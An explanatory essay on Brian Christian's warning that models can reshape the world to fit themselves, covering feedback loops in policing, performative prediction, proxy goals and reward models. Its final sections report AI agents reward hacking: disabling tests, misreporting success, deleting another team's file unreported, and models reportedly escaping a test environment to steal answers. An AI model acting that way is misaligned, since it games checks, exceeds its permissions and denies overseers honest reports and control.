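# Brian Christian's warning about losing control of the world to models

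## What Christian says in the book's conclusion

*The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the American nonfiction writer Brian Christian, is about machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Christian studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and interviewed about 100 people for the book. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), a review for military lawyers, goes through the book's three parts in turn. "Prophecy" deals with systems that predict, "Agency" with systems that act to collect rewards, and "Normativity" with systems that learn from people what to aim for.

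When Christian started work in 2016, one group of researchers worried about biased software in courts and banks, and another worried about future AI that people could not control. Christian suspected that both were working on the same problem. In Wiblin and Harris's *#92* (2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Christian described a range of systems from a parole score with six parameters to a language model with 100 billion. In both cases, people want the system to do what they mean but have trouble saying what that is. About half the people Christian tried the idea on agreed with it. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was an early supporter.

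Researchers call this difficulty the alignment problem, which gives the book its title. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Christian defines the problem on pages 12–13 as how to make sure that models capture human norms and values, understand what people intend and do what people want. He compares us to the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets exactly what he asked for and then can't stop it.

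Christian uses "model" for anything from a calculation that fits on a spreadsheet to a system that one might credibly call artificial intelligence. A model in this sense is a simplified, incomplete and usually formal description of part of the world, or of what someone wants, which people use to predict or decide. For example, a parole score describes how likely a person is to be arrested again. A reward function, the scheme of points that a learning system tries to maximise, describes what someone wants.

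### The assumptions Christian goes back to

In the conclusion, Christian admits that the book itself may have blind spots, according to a July 2021 overview of *The Alignment Problem*. One possible blind spot, discussed on pages 323–324, concerns the technique that the book's third part treats as most promising.

That technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns behaviour that earns a given reward, whereas here a researcher observes behaviour, such as a pilot flying a helicopter, and infers the reward the pilot is pursuing. The researcher has to assume some link between what people want and what they do. A common assumption is that the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(β × Q(a)), where Q(a) is how good the action is by the person's own standards and β is how reliably the person picks good actions. A person with a very large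 β nearly always picks the best action, and a person with a β of zero acts at random. The researcher then searches for the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable.

The method allows for mistakes, but Christian points out that it doesn't allow for a person who is still learning. The typical model treats the human as an expert whose behaviour has settled, such as an adult walking or a professional pilot flying, rather than a toddler or a trainee. This matters because the formula above models errors as random scatter around the right action, while beginners repeat the same mistake until someone corrects them. A system watching a toddler cross a room would have to attribute the falls to either random error or a preference for falling.

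On page 274, Christian gives an everyday example of the worry. He reads news headlines and social media in a private browser tab because he doesn't want recommendation systems to learn those habits and feed them back. The systems infer what he does, which is not the same as what he'd like to do more of. In a line posted to Goodreads' *The Alignment Problem Quotes*, he complains that our digital butlers don't seem to understand what we want, "much less who we hope to become."

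Another gap is that inferring one person's wishes gives little guidance on what to do for several people who want different things. Christian told Wiblin that he had planned a tenth chapter on this, but the book was already about 18 months late. The examples in the interview range from a Spotify account whose recommendations a two-year-old has ruined to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In that field, Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-20th century that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

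Small technical omissions like these can turn out badly, as an earlier chapter shows. On page 299 Christian describes research by Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley on machines that learn a person's preferences while taking orders from that person. Suppose the machine's model allows steak to be either good or bad and has no variable for being full. You order a steak at six and refuse another at seven. Under that model, one of those choices must be a mistake, so you are irrational and your orders are weak evidence of what you want. The missing variable has therefore given the machine a reason to disobey you.

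### The warning about models

In the interview, Wiblin paraphrased the book's closing pages as a warning that humanity is in danger of losing control over the course of events, more to models of the world in general than to AI or machine learning in particular. He said he wasn't completely sure what this meant.

Christian warns about losing control of the world to models. Judging by the answer he gave, he means that people build a simplified description, give it authority over decisions, and then live with a world that those decisions have reshaped to fit the description. On this reading, people can lose control even to a points table, which can't seize it as a machine, company or dictator might. He mentioned a self-driving car with no concept of jaywalking, and economic targets such as GDP, and said explicitly that he didn't see the problem as AI's alone.

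Recto's *The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian* (2021), a reader's review, quotes a longer passage from the book. Recto gives no page number, but the passage is plainly about the same matter. Christian writes that even if everyone working on AI ethics and safety succeeds, and we avoid the obvious catastrophes, we still have to resist the slide into "a world that increasingly is a formalism" while its models are shaping our lives and imaginations. So alignment research could succeed on its own terms and still leave this danger in place.

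Christian adapts remarks by two other writers in the passage. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued around 1990 that robots should look at their surroundings instead of building elaborate internal pictures of them, because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and never short of detail. Christian says that the best available model now stands in for the world and threatens to kill off the original. Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), was writing about behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained people by stimulus and response. She objected that such theories could become true, because modern society was already turning people into the predictable creatures the theories described. Christian applies her point to models, writing that the danger is not so much "that our models are false but that they might become ..."

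I think Christian's argument depends mainly on Arendt's remark, and Brooks's adds little. Ordinarily, people eventually discover that a model is false because it doesn't match the facts. But if they act on the model and the facts change to match it, they can no longer discover the error that way.

### The hopeful ending

On pages 327–328 Christian then turns to the people working on the problem, whom he compares to first responders who have arrived after the fire alarms went off. He predicts that the dominance of rigid procedure and of what is easy to count will "to some degree unravel", because it belongs to an earlier generation of software that people had to make by hand. He expects newer systems to be able to grasp intentions and preferences as well as explicit commands.

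The book's best evidence for this is a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. Nobody can easily write down a formula for a good backflip, so researchers showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like one. After about an hour of this feedback, the robot could do it. Christian told Jan Leike, one of the researchers, that one could imagine replacing the backflip with "helpfulness" or "kindness", and Leike replied that this was the whole point. If that works, people no longer have to choose something they can count to stand in for what they care about.

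However, a system that grasps people's intentions does so through a model of them, and Christian has just spent several pages on how such models mistake learners for experts and crowds for individuals. He partly concedes this difficulty when he says that the project of alignment "contains its own dangers". Models would therefore keep their hold over us, and the most we can hope for is that better models of what people want will replace worse ones. That would be a real gain, but people would be just as exposed to whatever the better models omit, and perhaps less inclined to look for it.

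### Map and territory

Mistaking a model for the real thing is usually called "confusing the map with the territory". Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer who founded a movement called general semantics, made the image famous in *Science and Sanity* (1933). The argument about models coming true is not his, and in the passage that Recto quotes, Christian names only Brooks and Arendt as authorities.

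Korzybski said that a map is not the territory it represents, but that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. People tend to remember only the first half. His example was a map of Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, which lie in that order from west to east. A map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw has the wrong structure and will lead a traveller astray. A map with the cities in the right order still leaves out the streets, people and weather, but the traveller only needs the relations between the marks to match the relations between the places, so that if one city lies east of another, its mark lies to the right.

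Korzybski's full claim matters because the slogan on its own can sound like an argument against all models. That argument would be silly, since travelers need maps to get to places like Warsaw. The full claim gives us a way to test a map, by asking whether it preserves the relations that a particular journey depends on.

When Wiblin asked him to explain the warning, Christian used a different saying, "All models are wrong, but some are useful." The statistician George Box wrote in a 1976 paper that all models are wrong, and used the longer wording in 1979. Box's example was the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. No real gas obeys it exactly, but engineers rely on it anyway. Box thought people should ask whether such a model is illuminating and useful, and that asking whether it is true is pointless. He also told scientists to worry about what is *importantly*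 wrong, and not about mice when there are tigers about. The blog essay *On modeling* illustrates Box's saying with a flat map, which ignores the curvature of the earth but still gets you from one place to another. A globe with enough detail for the trip would be too big to carry.

Both men were thinking of cases where the description doesn't change the thing described. A bad map can get a traveller lost, but it doesn't change where Warsaw is, and using the ideal gas law doesn't change how a gas behaves. Box's test of usefulness depends on this, because it compares the model with a world the model hasn't affected. Christian worries about cases where the model does affect the world. The title of his June 2021 interview on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, as given in CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), combined Box's saying with this worry: "If 'All Models Are Wrong,'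 Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?"

### Three claims in one warning

The warning combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. They are easiest to see in a case from the book's third chapter (page 84). A model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The correlation was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and gave those patients extra care, which kept them alive. The model didn't account for this care and recommended treating them as outpatients.

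One claim is that models leave things out, as this one left out the reason for the good results. Every model omits something, more or less by definition, and neither Korzybski nor Box would have disputed that, so the claim isn't much of a warning by itself.

Another claim, about psychology and institutions, is that people forget what is missing. It could be false in any given case, and it was false in this one, because the computer scientist Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, saw the danger and argued against using the most accurate model on real patients. In the National Academies' *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, Christian describes someone less well placed, a judge with decades on the bench who almost overnight has to use risk scores, which were never part of a judge's training. Such a judge may take the score for more than it is. Or the judge may know that it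 is crude and follow it anyway because the rules or the caseload leave little choice, so trouble can arise even when nobody has forgotten what is missing.

Christian's last claim is that models with power over the world do damage that models on paper do not. If a hospital had followed the pneumonia model's prediction that asthmatics were at low risk and sent them home, more of them would have died. The next batch of records would have included those deaths and made the prediction look worse. Christian, drawing on Arendt, fears the opposite cases, where people act on a wrong model and the new records then match it.

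## How a wrong model can change the world to match it

In the interview in Wiblin and Harris, Christian said that a wrong model can become right by "terraforming reality to match the simplifications of the model". Terraforming is a science-fiction term for altering a planet so that humans can live on it.

A model leaves something out, and an institution gives it authority over decisions. Those decisions change the world, or at least what people record about it. The new records then match the model, so nobody sees a reason to add what it left out.

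Christian's example is a self-driving car with no concept of jaywalking. The car kills people who cross in the middle of the road until nobody crosses there any more, which makes its initially false model of pedestrians accurate.

### The crash in Tempe

Christian was thinking of the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed her. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

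The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. With each new label it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It didn't place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of worries about false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to step in, was streaming a television show on a phone.

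Jaywalking is relevant because the software's rules for predicting where people would go assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict a midblock crossing from someone's movements, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Christian told Wiblin that the label flickered between cyclist and pedestrian tens of times a second, but the data show that it changed several times over about four seconds and was never the right category.

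The missing concept was only one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

The crash fits the first half of Christian's mechanism, since a model with a gap in it was driving a car. It doesn't fit the second half, in which the world changes to match the model, because Uber changed the model instead. Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, the software now treated jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a newer version of the software braked in time.

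The city did, however, change the site after the crash. The median strip beside it had signs telling people not to cross, but also a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk. The city replaced the bricks with rocks that were unsuitable for walking and added four more signs. This was almost literally terraforming, although the city might well have done the same after a crash with a human driver.

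A death on a public road is among the most visible results an error can have, so a wrong model can stay in use only if its mistakes are harder to notice.

### Patrols that confirm their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol, but those records partly reflect where police have already been. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists this among the technology's risks and notes that arrests are a poor measure of offending.

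Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 offences in Northside and 40 in Southside. Ten patrols go out every day, and each records one offence wherever it goes. If the police split the patrols in proportion to the records, six go to Northside and record six offences, and four go to Southside and record four. The totals are now 66 and 44, which is still a 60/40 split, and it will still be 60/40 a year later. Anyone who checks the forecast that 60% of recorded offences will come from Northside will find it exactly right.

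If all ten patrols go to the district with more records, the imbalance gets worse. After ten days the totals are 160 and 40, so Northside has 80% of the records. After 90 days it has 96%.

In this example the amount of crime never changes in either district. Only the records change, so the effect is smaller than the terraforming Christian describes. The records still mislead anyone who relies on them to understand the districts, and the people of Northside have to live with the extra patrols.

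*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that such loops don't depend on specially chosen numbers. It modelled two areas as an urn of red and black balls. Each day someone draws a ball to decide which area an officer visits, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. When crime is equal in both areas, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from the distribution Beta(r, b), where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The crime rate doesn't affect this distribution. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the share of red ends up at 60% on average, and usually between 50% and 70%.

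A small difference in crime rates makes the error much larger. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends them all to the second area. The team also tried the urn on two Oakland neighbourhoods, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. One neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the urn eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

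Their remedy is to discard some of the records. If an area gets 90% of the visits, the police should discard 90% of the records of crimes that officers discover there. In the example above, they would drop 60% of Northside's six daily records and 40% of Southside's four. That leaves 2.4 a day from each, and the totals drift towards an even split. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol, a widely used commercial program, close to the true rates.

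Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the fix assumes officers find crime at its true rate in the areas they visit. If officers search people more readily in Northside, the corrected records will still show more crime there.

### Models that are best for their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a more general theory of these loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction changes the outcome itself, as well as the record of it.

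D(θ) is the data that the world produces once people are using model θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller expected error on D(θ*), the data that θ* itself brings about. Retraining on those data gives the same model back. In the patrol example, every split is stable when patrols follow the forecast. A 50/50 forecast would bring in records that confirm it, and so would a 90/10 forecast.

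A variant of the paper's biased-coin example shows how a bank could arrive at a stable model. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted a 50% default rate. Each five-point increase in the prediction raises their interest rate enough to add one point to the actual default rate. The bank predicts 70%, and 74% default. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 75%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but some of the borrowers defaulted because its predictions raised their interest rates.

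Stability therefore means only that the data give no reason to change the model. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where nothing you hear challenges your beliefs. A different model might make everyone better off, but the bank has no data on what would happen under that model.

The model with the smallest error once its own effects are counted, which the theory calls performatively optimal, can be worse for the borrowers. With the numbers above, it predicts a default rate of about 83%. Only about 77% of the borrowers then default, so the prediction is too high. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller than at the stable point (0.183 against 0.188), because outcomes are easier to predict as they get closer to certain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as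 it is, from steering, which means pushing the world towards data that are easier to fit. Steering is close to Arendt's fear about behaviourism, except that a company can now steer people without intending to, by minimising an error score.

Some predictions defeat themselves instead, as the pneumonia model's would have done. If an app shows that a road is empty, drivers fill it up. So a wrong model comes true only if it has power and the decisions it leads to push the outcomes, or the records, towards its predictions.

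### Evidence from systems in use

The best recent measurement comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which analysed a randomised experiment on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips of celebrities telling people to rest, in order to get users to go to bed. In the group with the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

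Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so they had few chances to prove it wrong. The campaign put the videos in their feeds, they watched, and the recommender updated. If this is right, a deployed model had been wrong about people while its own choices kept the contrary evidence out of its data, and it took an accident to break the loop. (The accident also made the platform better at keeping people awake, but that is a fault in its goal.)

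Spoken English has moved a little towards ChatGPT's version of it, which is a low-stakes example of people changing to match a model. ChatGPT used words such as "delve" more often than people did, so it was slightly wrong as a model of how they talk. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) tracked these words through more than a million hours of recordings and found that people used them more in spontaneous speech after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

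Field evidence on policing is more limited than the theory. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that, in simulations of Baltimore, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than ordinary hotspot policing but amplified bias faster in most scenarios. *Predictions put into practice* evaluated a real pilot from 2013, in which Chicago police received a list of people at high risk of gun violence. Police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting, possibly because some officers used it to find leads. If so, the list helped produce the arrests that seemed to confirm it, but the study couldn't establish that this was the reason.

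The loop also requires people to act on the model's predictions, and sometimes they don't. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said they had never used the software's predictions to direct patrols. If so, the predictions could not have distorted the crime records, however inaccurate they were.

Bail judges seem more willing to follow a model. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases where judges received a recommendation with cases where they didn't. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright argues that a recommendation lets judges share the blame for a mistake, so they have less to lose by making one. If so, a model can influence judges who don't particularly trust its accuracy.

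In medicine the danger is hard to measure. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure in that group. More of them die without the machine, so the prediction looks sound. If the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out.

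Researchers can detect such a loop by giving similar people different predictions and comparing their outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, developed a statistical test based on this idea and found that it often works but can miss an effect when there are too few cases. They also note that collecting the cases may be unethical. For example, it would be wrong for a hospital to tell doctors that a patient is dying only to test the effect of the prediction. This helps explain why good measurements are scarce.

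### Whether human judgement is any better

A defender of models can reply that people simplify too, and often do it worse. A judge who relies on experience is also using a model, and nobody can inspect it. That model can also confirm itself, because a defendant whom the judge keeps in jail has no chance to show that he would have returned for trial.

Christian's book itself praises some of the evidence for this view. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that crude formulas often predict better than experts. You take a few relevant facts about a student, such as grades and test scores, put them on a common scale and add them up, without working out how much each should count. The formula ignores nearly everything else about the student, but it applies the same rule to every student, which experts tend not to do.

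Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar case about bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using records from New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could either cut pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 42% without increasing misconduct.

Those decisions were simulated, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied real judges in one US city who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, so the model was missing something useful, but few judges could supply it. This suggests that leaving the final decision to a person won't solve Christian's problem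 alone.

A weaker version of the same argument applies to policing. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a 2015 study found that PredPol outperformed human crime analysts' maps, although several of the study's researchers had a financial stake in the company.

But these comparisons score people and formulas against recorded outcomes, so they don't show whether anyone recorded the right outcome. In the example of the two districts, a police commander who correctly believed that crime was equal would predict an even split of the records. The software would predict 60/40, and its predictions would be more accurate every day.

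This weakens the case for models more when the records depend on where police patrol. Missed court dates are fairly reliable because the court records them regardless of patrols, so the criticism applies less to the New York result than to most others. A rearrest is a less reliable sign of a new crime because it also depends on whether police were around to see it.

The police in the example could easily discover their mistake if they were willing to ignore, for a week, a forecast that had never yet been wrong. If they assigned patrols by coin toss that week, they would get about 35 records from each district, and the 60/40 split would start to look wrong.

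## What happens when a simplified goal is pursued

In the interview in Wiblin and Harris, Christian also said that societies have adopted formal goals such as maximising quarterly profits or GDP per capita (the value of a country's output divided by its population). He said these goals "correlate to what we really care about…until they don't."

GDP figures can be perfectly accurate and still make a bad goal, because they leave out things that people value. A government that pursues GDP hard enough will sacrifice those things whenever doing so raises GDP. The problem with patrols is different, because arrest records misdescribe crime.

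Christian considers climate change and inequality to be alignment problems of this kind. He recalled discussing climate change in 2014 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Society had left variables such as sea level out of its reward function, and those variables "blew up" while society optimised for others. Inequality is also easy to leave out, because an average doesn't show how income is distributed. The average income of ten people is 50 whether they all earn 50 or one earns 410 and the other nine earn 10 each.

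### How a useful goal turns harmful

Suppose a town has 12 units of money to divide among roads (a), shops (b) and clean air (c). The true value to the town is √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit spent on any one of them adds less than the one before. An official measures success by √a + √b, which leaves out the air.

| Roads, shops, air | Official's measure | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
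| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The official sees two improvements in a row. The town gains from the first and then loses more than it gained.

The first move helped because clean air had more than its share of the money. At the start, an extra unit adds about 0.35 if the town spends it on roads and 0.18 if it spends it on air. At four units each, an extra unit adds 0.25 to either, and after that, taking more from air does more harm than good. The town doesn't fall below its starting point until air is down to about 0.9 units, so for most of the way the official can truthfully say that the town is better off than it was at the start.

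Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of them. More of any attribute always makes the person better off, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. If the robot optimises the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum.

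Pushing the omitted attributes to their minimum needn't be a disaster if that minimum is tolerable. But the paper's main theorem shows that, whichever attributes the proxy counts, the robot will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also assumes that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns guarantee this if the attributes' benefits and resource use simply add up, and each extra unit always requires at least some fixed amount of resources.

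In the town, air quality can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 4.90. If air quality could keep falling, and each lost unit hurt at least as much as the last, the damage would have no limit.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the robot keep constant everything the proxy omits, which is hard when nobody has a full list. Christian told Wiblin a joke researchers tell about this, in which an AI cures a patient's cancer and then kills the patient to keep its impact on the world small. He thought a method by Alex Turner was more interesting. It picks a few goals at random and checks whether they would still be achievable after an action. This works well in toy grid worlds, but how to scale it to real ones is far from obvious.

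The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always counts whatever would benefit most from extra resources. The official was right to count roads and shops at the start, but should have stopped or switched at four units each. The proof assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and that the person remains able to change the proxy. Applied to GDP, this means a poor country can reasonably pursue growth, provided it changes its goal before growth does more harm than good.

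A goal can also go wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose that reaching the real goal earns an agent 100 points but takes 1,000 steps each time, while holding on to the means earns 5 points a step. Pursuing the goal averages only 0.1 points a step, so the agent holds on to the means instead. Using GDP as a goal risks this mistake, because income is valuable mostly for what people can do with it.

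### Wiblin's objection

Wiblin replied that climate change was only analogous to an alignment problem, because people have long known that maximising profit conflicts with the public interest. He argued that climate change persists because particular groups benefit from it, while the majority either loses the political fight or can't coordinate.

In a simple example, ten countries can each pay 3 to cut their emissions, and each cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including the one that pays. If all ten cut, each pays 3 and gains 10. But whatever the others do, a country that cuts pays 3 for an extra benefit of 1 to itself, so none of them cuts. This happens even though every country has a complete and accurate model of its own welfare and none mistakes GDP for it.

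Christian called the objection "totally fair". He said it was a sobering reminder that advanced AI would arrive in a world where many parties race against and influence one another, so giving it the right goal wouldn't be enough.

This concession seriously weakens his argument. Changing the proxy works only if someone notices the harm and can act on it. Many people have noticed the harm from climate change, but no single person can change the goal. Replacing GDP with a better measure wouldn't fix that.

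Christian's description still fits individual companies. A firm that maximises profit pursues a goal that leaves out the climate, and a carbon tax works by adding the climate to that goal. But his warning about mistaking models for reality explains little about whether a country passes a carbon tax, which depends on who would pay it and how they vote.

### Asking people instead of picking a target

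Christian hoped that something like inverse reinforcement learning could break "the tyranny of these KPIs", the key performance indicators by which organisations judge themselves, though he admitted that this was "a little bit dreamy". People would say which of two hypothetical societies was flourishing more, much as they had compared clips of backflips. A system would then work out from their answers what to do about GDP and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

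The closest thing to a simplified goal in actual use is the reward model, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model is a neural network that learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(B's score − A's score)). If A scores one point higher, that probability is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

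Like most inverse reinforcement learning, a reward model simplifies people by treating their errors as random. In the University of Oxford's alumni interview *Brian Christian*, Christian said the algorithms had no real way yet to account for people acting on impulse and emotion.

Christian later studied these models for a doctorate at Oxford from 2023 to 2026, with a thesis called *What Humans Want*. On a University of Oxford page about his research, he describes them as "promising, but incomplete" tools for capturing human norms, preferences and values.

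Christian's first large study of reward models, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), tested ten leading open-source ones. It had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and fragments of words that language models work with, and each of these models has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them.

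One developer had built two reward models from the same preference data, one on Google's language model Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based model to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to scraps of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The team suspects that these words appear mostly in the rejected answers in the training data, and that the models therefore learned to mark down the words themselves.

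The rankings also depended on two things that have little to do with what people value. One was the wording of the question. When the team asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the ranking for the best. The other was how common a word was. Many models favoured common words, even after the team allowed for how positive the words were.

The team then compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users of a website where visitors see two things and choose which they rank higher. The rank correlation between a reward model and the users averaged 0.29, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. Out of more than 7,000 items, the users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. The users ranked "Black people" about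 203rd, and the models ranked it about 6,591st.

These numbers probably make the models look worse than they are. The website's users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Developers also build reward models to judge whole answers in a conversation, so ranking items such as the universe and sliced bread is a strange way to test them.

An automated search for longer answers to "What is the best thing ever?" produced a more worrying result. The Gemma-based model gave 9.68 points, about twice the score of "LOVE" on the one-word question, to a string that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Nobody would choose that answer, but the search had pushed the score far past the point where it tracked what people like, as the official did with roads and shops. Developers limit this in training by penalising a chatbot for drifting too far from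 its original behaviour, which is similar to holding omitted attributes constant.

### Where a reward model's values come from

The split between love and freedom was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the ten models on 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as success and freedom) or communion (such as love and family). Llama-based models leaned towards agency and Gemma-based ones towards communion. On average, five of a Gemma-based model's ten best tokens were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

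The same split was already present in the underlying language models before any training on human preferences. To test whether preference training could override it, the team trained its own reward models from both model families, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed with more data, and roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it. For a third family, Qwen, 100,000 wasn't enough. Another group's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although its training method may preserve such biases.

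This is a problem for the idea of comparing societies. People would disagree about how much freedom is worth relative to close relationships, and the system's answer would depend partly on which language model an engineer had started from.

Even so, a good reward model would probably be a better guide to flourishing than GDP, which doesn't count love or freedom at all. But its omissions are harder to find. Any economics textbook lists what GDP leaves out, while Christian's team had to score whole vocabularies to learn what reward models undervalue. Even a perfect reward model would give the ten countries above no reason to cut their emissions.

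### Agents that cheat

Christian also predicted in his book that easily counted measures would have less influence once machines could understand what people intend. AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, now understand most instructions well, but some still pursue whatever the task's checks count. Researchers call this reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

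The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store, and the task measured free space but not the effect on other teams' work. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

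The spread is encouraging because it suggests developers can greatly reduce cheating. Google's newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. However, these rates don't show whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. The agent that deleted the file may simply have failed to check who was using it.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and told them not to cheat. The strictest version of the instruction cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the models understood it well enough to change their behaviour, but some still cheated. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

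This is probably because understanding a request doesn't determine how a system will act on it. Developers often train agents by rewarding them when an automatic check passes. A shortcut that passes the check without completing the task earns the same reward as honest work, so training can reinforce the shortcut even in a model that can identify what the user wanted. Christian was right that machines would get better at interpreting intentions, but training still uses the crude target he hoped to escape.

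Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. On his website, Christian lists a paper about the incident. The paper's title describes the test's "binary performance metric" as an "unexamined cause". A pass/fail score records whether an agent got the right answer, but not how.

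## How the warning differs from other accounts of losing control

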